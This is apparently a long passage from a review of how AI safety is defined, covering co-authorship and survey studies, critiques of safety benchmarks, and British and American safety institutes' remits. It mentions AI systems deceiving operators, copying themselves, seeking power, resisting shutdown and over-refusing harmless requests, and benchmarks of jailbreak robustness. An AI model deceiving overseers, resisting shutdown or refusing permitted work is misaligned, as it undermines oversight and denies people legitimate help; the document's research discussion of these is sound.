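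Funding is another possible cause of the growth. About 600 of the safety papers in the 2026 post had a connection to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and the acknowledgements in 120 of them mentioned the foundation Open Philanthropy. But the proportion of papers with such a connection fell from five of nine in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026, so most of the growth came from researchers outside these organisations. A few funders' definitions therefore seem unlikely to have produced it directly, though researchers can follow an influential agenda without taking money from the people who wrote it. The post also estimates that it missed about 10% of the affiliations.

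A better test would need a change in a definition that affected some researchers and not others. For example, one conference might add AI safety to its list of topics while a similar conference did not. Comparing submissions to each before and after the change would give some idea of its effect, but someone would still have to check whether researchers had started new projects or submitted the same work under a new heading.

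## Studies of researchers: co-authorship, interviews and surveys

Counts of papers show what researchers write about, but not whether people with different ideas of AI safety belong to separate groups. For example, they don't show whether people who study deceptive models work with people who study biased hiring. A few studies therefore look at the researchers themselves, by mapping who writes papers with whom, examining how a community works, or sending out questionnaires.

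### Who writes with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller looked for a divide between AI safety research and AI ethics research, which covers fairness, accountability, transparency and the present social effects of AI. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept the 11,831 that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check from each title and abstract whether the paper's main topic was safety or ethics, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

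The second step was necessary because the keywords were loose. The safety list includes words as ordinary as "testing" and "validation". In a trial on 225 hand-labelled papers, the keywords caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but with false positive rates of 41% and 56%. The model's decisions look more reliable. Two people checked 120 of them and agreed with each other on 111. (Roytburg and Miller report this as a Cohen's kappa of 0.925, but 111 ÷ 120 is the plain rate of agreement, with no allowance for luck.)

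Their main result is a homophily of 83.1%. Homophily is the tendency to associate with similar people, measured here as the share of co-author ties that join two people from the same field. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe work on safety, and Dev, Ema and Farid work on ethics. Each person has written a paper with both of the others in their field, and Chloe has also written one with Dev. Six of the seven ties are within a field, so homophily is 86%.

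A high figure proves little without a comparison. If nine in ten researchers worked on safety and everybody drew co-authors by lot, homophily would be 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, although nobody had preferred their own field. Researchers therefore compare the real network with a "null model", an artificial network without the pattern they are looking for. Roytburg and Miller used two:

- Shuffled labels: keep every tie, but hand out the labels "safety" and "ethics" again at random.
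- Rewired ties: keep each person's number of co-authors, but reconnect the ties at random.

For the six friends, shuffling the labels gives an average homophily of 40%, because only two of each person's five possible partners share their label. But one shuffle in ten restores the original trios and gives 86% again, so a network of six people would provide only weak evidence. Roytburg and Miller had 4,564 authors in their network, after removing everyone with only one paper, and ran each null model 1,000 times. The null models almost never produced a figure as high as theirs. Based on the percentages they report, random pairing would give a homophily of roughly 50%.

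The choice of null model matters. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities in the Computer Science* (2025) applied a similar test to computer scientists in general and found strong homophily by race among White, East Asian and Indian researchers. It did not find the homophily among men that some earlier studies had reported, possibly because those studies had not properly controlled for network structure.

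### Authors who fit neither side

Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing the number of safety keywords it matched by the total number of keywords it matched. They classed a paper as pure safety if it scored 1, pure ethics if it scored 0, and mixed if it scored anything in between. They scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers. Only 9.5% of papers were mixed, but among authors with two or more papers, 51% were mixed, 27% were pure safety and 22% were pure ethics.

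Roytburg and Miller do not explain how these mixed authors enter the headline figure, but their other figures narrow the possibilities. They report that 73.5% of ties involving a safety author are with other safety authors, and that the equivalent figure for ethics is 68.2%. Out of every 1,000 ties, 831 are within a field and 169 are between fields, so these percentages imply about 469 ties within safety and 362 within ethics. Those add up to 831, which means the calculation includes no ties to a third group. The mixed authors must therefore have been left out or counted in the safety and ethics groups.

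Leaving out the mixed authors would not produce these figures either. Under the paper's definitions, a pure safety author has no ethics keywords on their record and a pure ethics author has no safety keywords, so any paper they wrote together would make at least one of them mixed. A network of only pure authors would therefore have no ties between the two groups, and homophily would be 100% by definition. The 169 ties between the groups must involve people with mixed records, whom Roytburg and Miller apparently assigned to one side, perhaps according to which kind of keyword was more common. They have published their code, so other researchers can check this.

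Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". But if they assigned mixed authors to a side, someone with six safety papers and four ethics papers could count as a safety author. The figure would then show how often co-authors lean the same way, which is a much weaker kind of separation.

Some of the homophily is also automatic, because the labels come from the same papers as the ties. Imagine that researchers have no preference between the fields. Each writes two papers, with a different partner each time, and every pair tosses a coin to choose between safety and ethics. Half the researchers end up with one paper of each kind, and another toss decides their side. Two people who wrote a safety paper together then each have a three in four chance of counting as safety authors, so the chance that they have the same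 label is

(3/4)² + (1/4)² = 62.5%.

Two researchers who wrote both their papers together would have identical records, so any rule based on keywords would give them the same label. Shuffling authors' labels does not account for this, because a shuffled label no longer depends on what the author wrote. A better test would shuffle the topics among the papers and then recalculate each author's label. The real figure might still be well above that baseline, but nobody can tell from the published results how far above.

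The 51% figure may also overstate how many of these researchers work in both fields. "Interpretability" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so a paper about the inner workings of a model can match both. If about one paper in ten is mixed for reasons like this, a specialist with ten papers in a single field has about a 63% chance of being labelled mixed.

The choice of keyword lists also partly determines the result, because two lists can be used to identify only two fields and whatever lies between them. A third list for safety engineering, with terms such as "hazard analysis" and "safety case", might have revealed another group. It would be more informative to cluster researchers by their co-authorship ties alone and then look at what the people in each cluster study.

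### A few people in the middle

The study's abstract also states that 5% of papers are responsible for more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics, but the results give this figure for authors. Roytburg and Miller looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author, such as Ana–Chloe–Dev–Farid. The 5% of authors with the most co-authors were on 88.1% of these chains.

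The figure was 86.4% when the labels were shuffled at random, so it doesn't show that the bridge between the two communities is fragile. A small number of prolific people link almost everyone in the network, including people in the same field. Shuffling the labels also made little difference when Roytburg and Miller removed the best-connected authors. After they took out 50, the share of chains that passed through the top 1% fell from 58% to 13% with the real labels and from 53% to 14% with shuffled ones.

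Co-authorship chains of five steps or fewer link 23.6% of pairs of safety authors, compared with 16.9% of pairs with one author from each field. If the field labels were assigned at random, 21.5% of cross-field pairs would be linked this closely, so the fields are somewhat separate. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors are linked this closely, so an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to have a short chain to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. The fields look more like a fairly close-knit safety group and a more scattered ethics group than like two closed communities.

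### Whether there was ever a schism

Roytburg and Miller call the divide a "schism". Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of large language models, had already objected to this word in a 2023 essay, *Talking about a "schism" is ahistorical*. A schism is a split in something once whole, and she argued that people worried about all-powerful AI and people who study the harm that real systems do had never been one group.

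The co-authorship data cannot settle this. They begin in 2020, when both fields already existed, and Roytburg and Miller give only one homophily figure for the whole period, which cannot show whether the two sides were moving apart. Roytburg and Miller's history of the fields fits Bender's view fairly well, since they trace safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky and ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. However, there was at least one early attempt at a common programme. The 2015 research priorities document covered privacy and unemployment as well as the control of superintelligent machines.

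### Inside the safety community

*What holds AI safety together*, a forum post by two social science PhD students, maps co-authorship within AI safety alone. They worried that selecting papers by keyword would distort the picture of such a fragmented field, so they picked 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 by hand to represent what practitioners see as the canon. They started from landmark papers and checked their choices against reading lists.

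The students also reduced the influence of papers with many authors, which can dominate a network. A paper with *n* authors creates *n*(*n* − 1)/2 ties, so one paper with 50 authors creates as many ties as 1,225 papers with two authors each. They gave each tie a weight of 1/√(*n* − 1), which is 1/7 for a paper with 50 authors and reduces the total weight of its ties from 1,225 to 175.

More than 95% of the 1,815 authors belonged to one connected network. Academics and company researchers formed distinct clusters within it, and a small group of people with more than one affiliation connected the clusters. The students concluded that AI safety is more a "trading zone" than a unified field, with institutions exchanging knowledge, money and computing power but keeping their independence. Readers objected that 200 papers were too few and that a canon chosen from these lists would reflect the taste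 of the people who wrote the lists. The sample also cannot show a gap between safety and ethics, because it was never meant to include ethics as a separate group.

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, examines how people in the field came to work together, which co-authorship networks do not explain. They describe an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and trace it to effective altruism, the study of existential risk, and longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a moral priority. They analyse four parts of its culture: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

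Ahmed and colleagues argue that building the AI safety community and producing its research reinforce each other. Members call this work "field-building", according to UC Santa Cruz (2025), which hosted a talk by Ahmed. Ahmed and colleagues give the example of an imaginary computer science student who joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and finds online forums about the future of AI. The discussions persuade her to work on risks from AI, so she takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads safety papers on the forums in her spare time. By then the same community has influenced her career and her idea of which risks matter.

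Money from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried helped the community. His FTX Future Fund paid for many of its projects in 2022. The fund closed when his company went bankrupt that year, but the community carried on. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a forum post, maps about 115 organisations in the field, including funders, policy institutes, training programmes and government bodies.

Much of this activity takes place outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk avoided academia's problems by forming their own intellectual community, but perhaps lost some of academia's strengths too. The co-authorship evidence is also limited, because a conference database will omit much of what people write outside universities.

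Ahmed and colleagues explain convincingly how one definition of AI safety could spread through friends, reading lists, jobs and grants. But they chose to study people drawn together by existential risk, so their finding that existential risk is central is unsurprising. An engineer who writes safety cases for aircraft software would probably never appear on these forums. Ahmed and colleagues also acknowledge that they do not explore the AI ethics community in depth. Ethics researchers may well have their own reading lists and favourite funders, and without a comparison it is hard to know which practices are peculiar to AI safety and which are normal for a young field.

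The paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* about AI and power. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes its editors' argument that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what can appear in mainstream computer science publications. This critical starting point may have influenced which practices the paper focused on, but it does not make the description wrong.

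People in one community can still disagree. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports 17 interviews with AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewers met more opposition to such views than they had expected. However, the questions left little room for disagreement about the field's purpose. For example, the interviewers asked which research direction would reduce *existential* risk the most, a question that assumes the purpose of AI safety is to reduce that risk.

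### Surveys of what researchers know and believe

A survey can reach people outside the safety community. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), Severin Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of them authors of papers at the NeurIPS conference. About 10% replied, and he had 111 respondents, of whom 87 reached the last third of the questionnaire. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) He asked how well they knew four terms from AI safety:

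| Term | Meaning | Know it well or fairly well | Have never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising systems as they become more capable than people | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on | 21% | 63% |
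| Coherent extrapolated volition | Designing AI to do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 8% | 77% |

Among respondents, 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 37% knew at least a little about it. The abstract's statement that only 21% "had heard of" it is therefore too strong.

Field concludes that many AI experts are unfamiliar with AI safety, but all four terms come from alignment research, so it would be more accurate to say that they are unfamiliar with that field's vocabulary. He did not ask about hazards, safety integrity levels or fairness, so a specialist in railway signalling might appear to know nothing about AI safety. Some respondents may also have known an idea without knowing its name, since 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, a standard way of describing how machine learning models learn. About half agreed that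 advanced AI systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts.

He also found two clusters of belief. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to agree that people could always switch it off and that others overstate catastrophic risks. Others saw future AI as an agent that people might fail to control. Respondents who knew the safety terms were more likely to be in the second group. For example, 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

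Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. That is possible, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23, so either variable accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. None clearly changed people's minds. This result doesn't support his explanation, though a few minutes' reading is a weak test of whether knowledge changes opinions.

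The survey is weakest as a comparison between communities. Every average Field reports for safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that the group contained only seven people. Most of them had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship programme through which he ran the study. Their answers were very different from those of academics and industry staff, but so small a group, drawn mostly from one programme, cannot represent safety researchers as a whole.

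The overall results don't fit a simple division. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Yet 43% thought people generally overstate catastrophic risks, which is compatible with wanting colleagues to take them seriously.

Field also describes earlier surveys and interviews. The largest survey, by the research group AI Impacts, covered thousands of AI researchers, and roughly 40% of them put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%. In 2022 Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts about their views on AI risk.

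### Asking for a definition

The questions in these surveys are about how likely a catastrophe is, when machines will outperform people, or whether respondents recognise a term. None is about what researchers count as AI safety. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues surveyed ranked a standard terminology as an improvement for AI *security* that would take few resources, but that shows only that they saw a problem with the terminology.

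A few of the free-text answers in Field's survey suggest what such a question might reveal. When he asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, two respondents described catastrophic risks other than an AI takeover. One said people think the risk comes from rogue AI rather than from "slow structural harms to society that accumulate", such as fake news and rising inequality. The other was more worried about "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

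Co-authorship is weak evidence of what researchers count as AI safety. Two people may write together because they share a supervisor, and a fairness researcher who has never met anyone from an alignment team might still agree with them that a biased lending model is a safety problem. Interviews can uncover researchers' views and their reasons for working together, but usually cover only a few dozen selected people. Surveys can reach many more, but they record only what people say they believe. A reviewer who claims to hold a broad definition may still reject papers that fall outside a narrow one.

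Researchers could test directly whether rival definitions of AI safety belong to separate communities. They would give their colleagues in the field short descriptions of cases, such as the clinic's decimal comma, the drug dealer's false history, the biased lending model and an agent that resists being switched off, and ask which belong to AI safety. They could then compare each person's answers with who their co-authors were and which papers they had accepted as reviewers. If answers varied as much within groups of co-authors as between them, the definitions would not belong to separate communities, even if the groups rarely wrote papers together.

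## Tests of what safety benchmarks measure

Researchers also show what they mean by safety when they build a benchmark, a standard test that turns a model's answers into a score. They choose the questions and decide which answers count as safe. Other people can then check what the score measures, which is difficult to do with a definition in words. For example, if a new model scores higher than an old one on a test of truthfulness, it may be more honest or may just know more.

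In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether improvements in general capability could explain higher scores on about 30 safety benchmarks for language models. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting such improvements as progress on safety.

### A single score for capability

They began with 12 standard tests of abilities such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. They gave these to 26 chat models, which developers had trained to follow instructions, and separately to 27 base models, which had only learned to predict text. Then they rescaled each test to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and combined each model's results into one number:

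*C* = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂

Here *z*₁ is the model's rescaled result on the first test and *w*₁ is that test's weight. The weights come from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most. Among chat models, this sum alone accounted for about 71% of the variation in results, because a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others.

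Finally, they compared *C* with each safety score, after turning every scale so that higher meant safer. They used Spearman's correlation, which depends only on the order of the models. When no two models tie, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's rank on capability and its rank on safety.

Suppose the clinic is choosing between five models for its prescribing assistant, and a vendor supplies these invented scores:

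| Model | Capability | Rejects medical myths | Keeps records private when tricked | Lacks knowledge of poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 31 | 64 | 90 |
| B | 35 | 44 | 88 | 81 |
| C | 50 | 58 | 70 | 52 |
| D | 65 | 79 | 55 | 60 |
| E | 80 | 75 | 81 | 38 |
| Correlation with capability | | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |

On medical myths, only D and E are out of order, so Σ*d*² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12 ÷ 120 = 0.9. The clinic would more than double its score by replacing model A with model E, without anyone doing any safety research. On privacy, the correlation is 0, so a model's capability doesn't help predict how well it keeps secrets. On poisons, the more capable models are generally more dangerous, and will probably stay so unless somebody removes the knowledge or restricts access to it.

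### What the correlations were

Ren and colleagues found all three patterns. The results below are for chat models.

| What the benchmark is meant to test | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Robustness to fixed sets of misleading text | ANLI | 0.82 |
| Robustness to jailbreaks | HarmBench, with three kinds of attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
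| Social bias, when the text doesn't settle the question | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −0.37 |
| Social bias, when the text contains the answer | BBQ, disambiguated questions | 0.77 |
| Not agreeing with users just to please them | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lack of knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

For comparison, maths scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of about 0.82, so TruthfulQA scores track general capability about as closely as maths scores on one exam track those on the other. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low and concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability.

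Their results for calibration show that the choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of topic. One common measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. Another, root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score adds two things together:

Brier score = average of (*a* − *c*)² + average of *a*(1 − *a*),

where *c* is the model's stated confidence and *a* is how often it is right at that confidence. Only the first part measures calibration. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A second model is always 95% confident but right only 90% of the time. It is overconfident, yet its Brier score is 0.0025 + 0.09 = 0.0925, and lower is better. A developer who reported this improvement as better calibration would be wrong, perhaps without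 knowing it.

Some results are less certain than they appear in the table. MACHIAVELLI is a set of text adventure games used to score how far an agent seeks power and behaves unethically. In one version of the study, more capable chat models sought more power (a correlation of −0.46 between capability and safety). The version that Ren and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference used 22 chat models, and the more capable ones sought less power (+0.46). The correlations for the other two MACHIAVELLI scores also changed sign but stayed about the same size, so a reversed scale seems a more likely explanation than the change of models. The correlation for BBQ's ambiguous questions also changed, from −0.37 to +0.29.

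### Safety as what capability leaves unsolved

Based on these results, Ren and colleagues proposed defining AI safety, within machine learning research, as a set of research goals that are "empirically separable from generic capabilities advancements". They wanted researchers to pursue "differential" progress, which improves safety more than everything else.

The argument is partly that a problem that shrinks as models improve needs less of a safety budget than one that persists, because companies will make models more capable whether or not safety researchers help. It is also about honesty, since Ren and colleagues describe companies that report capability gains as safety gains to improve their image, and researchers who describe ordinary capability work as safety to win grants. They add that people often accept a paper as safety research because a well-known safety team wrote it.

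Unlike the Safety Conception, this definition doesn't require reviewers to judge researchers' motives. But a property can matter for safety and still improve with capability. A better vision system might have prevented the 2016 Tesla crash in Florida, so building one is safety work under a definition based on accidents. Vision models' scores on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that are hard to classify, had a correlation of 0.98 with their ordinary accuracy, so under the 2024 definition, work on this kind of robustness is capability research. Carmakers may well pay for better vision anyway, which is a good reason for a safety foundation to spend its money elsewhere, but the crash is still a safety problem.

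A high correlation also doesn't show how safe the best model is. If five models, from least to most capable, give dangerous doses in 10%, 9%, 8%, 7% and 6% of cases, the correlation is perfect, but none of them is safe enough for clinical use. Ren and colleagues partly accept this in the NeurIPS version, where they write that properties that improve with scale are still worth measuring, and that more capable models may improve on a problem without completely solving it.

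A low correlation with capability does not by itself show that a benchmark measures safety either. Random scores would have a correlation near 0 with capability, and they would not measure safety. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation may reflect flaws in the data.

The published version also recommends that new safety *methods* raise the correlation, so that future models become safer as they become more capable. This goal is sensible but in tension with the definition. If a new training method made larger models steadily harder to jailbreak, resistance to jailbreaks would start to correlate with capability, and further work on it would no longer count as safety research. Ren and colleagues would be content for researchers to move on to another problem then. Their rule therefore works better as advice about what to study next than as a boundary for the field.

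### Models that already exist

A correlation across existing models also can't show what would happen if a developer changed one of them. Even with a correlation of 0.9 among the original models, training model A in the clinic's table to reject medical myths might raise its score from 31 to 70 while its capability stayed at 20.

A reader raised a related problem in reply to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the researchers' post summarising their study. More capable models tend to come out later, when developers know more about safety training, so a correlation may partly reflect that added knowledge. The reader added that if developers began removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, the correlation for WMDP could turn positive without any change to the benchmark. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations are not causal and may not persist in later models, but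 defended them as a practical starting point for working out which problems will remain as models grow.

In the study's data, the correlation between capability and safety differed between base models and chat models. For jailbreaks written by people, it was −0.79 among base models and −0.31 among chat models. On a test of refusing to help with cyberattacks, the NeurIPS version reports −0.25 for base models and +0.55 for chat models. The two groups differ mainly in the extra training that chat models receive, so that training probably changed the correlation.

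The sample of 26 models is also less varied than it might seem, because eight of the chat models were different sizes of a single model, Qwen 1.5. All 26 were open models from 2023 and 2024, much weaker than today's.

### Benchmarks that share a name

In September 2026, Desai, Truong and colleagues published a larger test, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, which ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, such as refusal, bias or privacy. If the benchmarks do measure those concepts, two tests of bias should rank the models similarly, and more similarly than a test of bias and a test of reasoning do. They dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems.

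Capability benchmarks with the same label mostly agreed, but safety benchmarks with the same label often did not. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, some pairs had correlations near or below zero. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with other tests of the same label, although more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour.

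In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and the accuracy score does not separate the two. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on a reasoning test than to rankings on other bias tests. Recent commercial releases often include BBQ as their only measure of bias.

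Agreement between benchmarks also depended on how they scored answers. Those that used another language model as the judge tended to rank models similarly, whatever they were supposed to test. Benchmarks that produce similar rankings therefore may not be measuring the same concept.

These findings support the 2024 warning, and they held when Desai and colleagues analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately. They are not an exact replication, because the benchmarks and statistics differ. The weak correlations also don't show that the safety benchmarks are badly made, because a model might treat women fairly and old people unfairly, and two good tests of bias would then disagree. Desai and colleagues make a similar point, and *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) notes that people dispute what "bias" and "fairness" mean.

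Benchmarks for refusal and over-refusal came closer to measuring what their names suggest. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to over-refuse, meaning they turned down more harmless ones. A developer that reports only how often its model refuses harmful requests can improve its safety score with a model that refuses nearly every request.

### A model that always answers "unsafe"

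Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a simple example of this among benchmarks for AI agents. R-Judge shows a model 571 records of what agents did and asks whether each was unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores

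F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 ÷ (0.527 + 1) = 0.69.

Five of the 21 real models scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

Wang and colleagues also compared 18 models on three agent benchmarks and got three different rankings. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, came first on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. On R-Judge, it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless, the worst result of any model. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt as safe, so a model can look safe partly because it is incompetent.

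Correlations from small samples of models can be misleading. Among seven models, those that were safer on AgentHarm tended to be worse at recognising harmless records (a correlation of −0.64), but among 18 models the correlation was 0.02. The correlation between general knowledge and avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios weakened from −0.44 among 21 models to −0.16 among 40, though the uncertainty was too large to establish a real change. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose dangerous tools, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general ability. The correlation between safety and capability seems to depend on which models are tested and what each benchmark counts as safe.

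### From a score to harm

A benchmark that measures refusal well may still be a poor measure of harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and defined AI safety broadly as work to prevent or reduce harm from AI. It found that 81% tested only risks that their makers had specified in advance, and 79% relied mainly on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms, although risk is usually defined by both the likelihood and the severity of harm.

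A safety score may reflect a company's filters rather than its model. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect results because the companies' filters blocked the test prompts before they reached the models. These results are useful evidence about the service a customer buys, but they don't show how the models would behave without the filters.

Yu and colleagues propose bringing benchmark scores closer to real use by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse by how common such requests are. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model from Anthropic, refused 97.8% of requests in a benchmark's self-harm category and 84.8% of those for sexual content. These categories made up 0.05% and 5.93% of requests in a collection of real conversations. The formula therefore gives about 11 unrefused requests per million for self-harm and 9,000 per million for sexual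 content. Yu and colleagues print a figure equivalent to 1,200 per million for sexual content, which does not follow from their formula. The formula also counts replies without weighing their severity, and one reply that encourages a suicide could do more harm than thousands of explicit stories.

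## How governments and safety institutes define their remit

Governments test AI models too, and an institute's remit determines which harms it looks for with public money. An official definition of AI safety may come with a budget, a staff and special access to companies' models, whereas anyone can ignore a researcher's benchmark. Governments also keep dated records of their definitions, so people can compare the wording from one year to the next. But a remit states only what a government intends, and the institute's staff may do something different.

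### What Britain meant by safety in 2023

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The month before, it had published a paper describing misuse, harms to society such as biased advice, and the possibility of people losing control of advanced systems.

The UK government set up its AI Safety Institute at the same time as the summit. The government's founding document for the institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), defines AI safety as "the understanding, prevention, and mitigation of harms from AI". These harms can be deliberate or accidental, can affect one person or the whole world, and can be physical, psychological, social or economic. This definition is about as broad as the Safety Conception that Harding and Kirk-Giannini later proposed.

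The institute's remit was narrower than its definition. It would study the most advanced models, along with single-purpose systems that had a high potential for harm. A bank's biased lending model fits the definition, because an unfair refusal is an economic harm, but the institute would have tested it only if officials thought the potential harm was high. Its first evaluations would cover four areas:

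- dual-use capabilities, such as helping people carry out cyberattacks, make weapons or run disinformation campaigns
- societal impacts, including biased outputs, privacy harms and systemic discrimination
- system safety and security, such as whether attackers can break a model's safeguards
- loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself

The institute working under this definition had government money but little power. The government had already put £100 million into the taskforce that became the institute, and promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided the need continued. The institute was not a regulator, and it would not declare any system safe or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one.

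The same document defines "AI security" separately, as protecting AI systems from malicious attackers who might damage them, steal them or leak information about them.

### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", though Kyle also promised that its work "won't change".

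Both statements could be true only if the institute had been doing very little work on bias. Its 2023 priorities included bias, and one of its early case studies was about it, according to We Count's summary, *AI Safety Institute Approach to Evaluations*. Freedom of speech was not one of the four areas. Fortune (2025) reported that the institute had also stopped working on disinformation, but the press release doesn't mention it. The 2023 paper listed disinformation campaigns as a form of misuse, so researchers could presumably still study them as a security threat.

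Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that other parts of his department were dealing with bias, citing the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on discrimination, and a programme on AI assurance. The government may therefore have moved this work rather than stopped it, though only spending records could show whether total spending on it fell. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, said he was "deeply concerned" (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, The Independent).

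The meaning of "security" changed too. In 2023 it meant protecting AI systems from people, but in the new name it mainly means stopping people from using AI to harm others. The new meaning covers fraud such as using a chatbot to write a fake letter from a bank, which the earlier one did not.

Loss of control remained part of the remit even though it involves no human attacker. Kyle warned in his letter that risks could come "from the models themselves", and he repeated the point in a written statement to MPs, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025). In July 2025 the institute announced the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for alignment research, which readers might not expect from the institute's name.

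In 2023 the government argued that only governments could test for dangers to national security, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. Kyle gave two more reasons for emphasising security, saying that the AI abilities most relevant to national security had clearly improved over the previous 18 months and that the new name matched what the public expected of such a body.

The argument about sensitive knowledge is the strongest. A university can check whether a chatbot gives worse advice to women, but it can't easily ask a weapons laboratory whether a chatbot's recipe for a weapon would work. This justifies making security a priority, but it doesn't show that the institute should stop studying bias, especially since companies had promised the government priority access to their systems and few universities have such access.

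### The American institute

In October 2023 the White House under President Biden made "safe and secure" AI the first of eight principles for federal policy. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, then set up the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department published the institute's strategy in May 2024, with two core principles: "beneficial AI depends on AI safety" and AI safety depends on science.

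On 3 June 2025, President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he said censorship and regulations had been used "under the guise of national security". CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also look for backdoors in rival countries' AI systems, compare those systems with American ones, and oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

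The word "demonstrable" matters because testers can show today that a model finds flaws in software, but they can't show in the same way that a future model will escape human control. CAISI's list of tasks doesn't mention loss of control, although the words "such as" allow for tasks it doesn't name.

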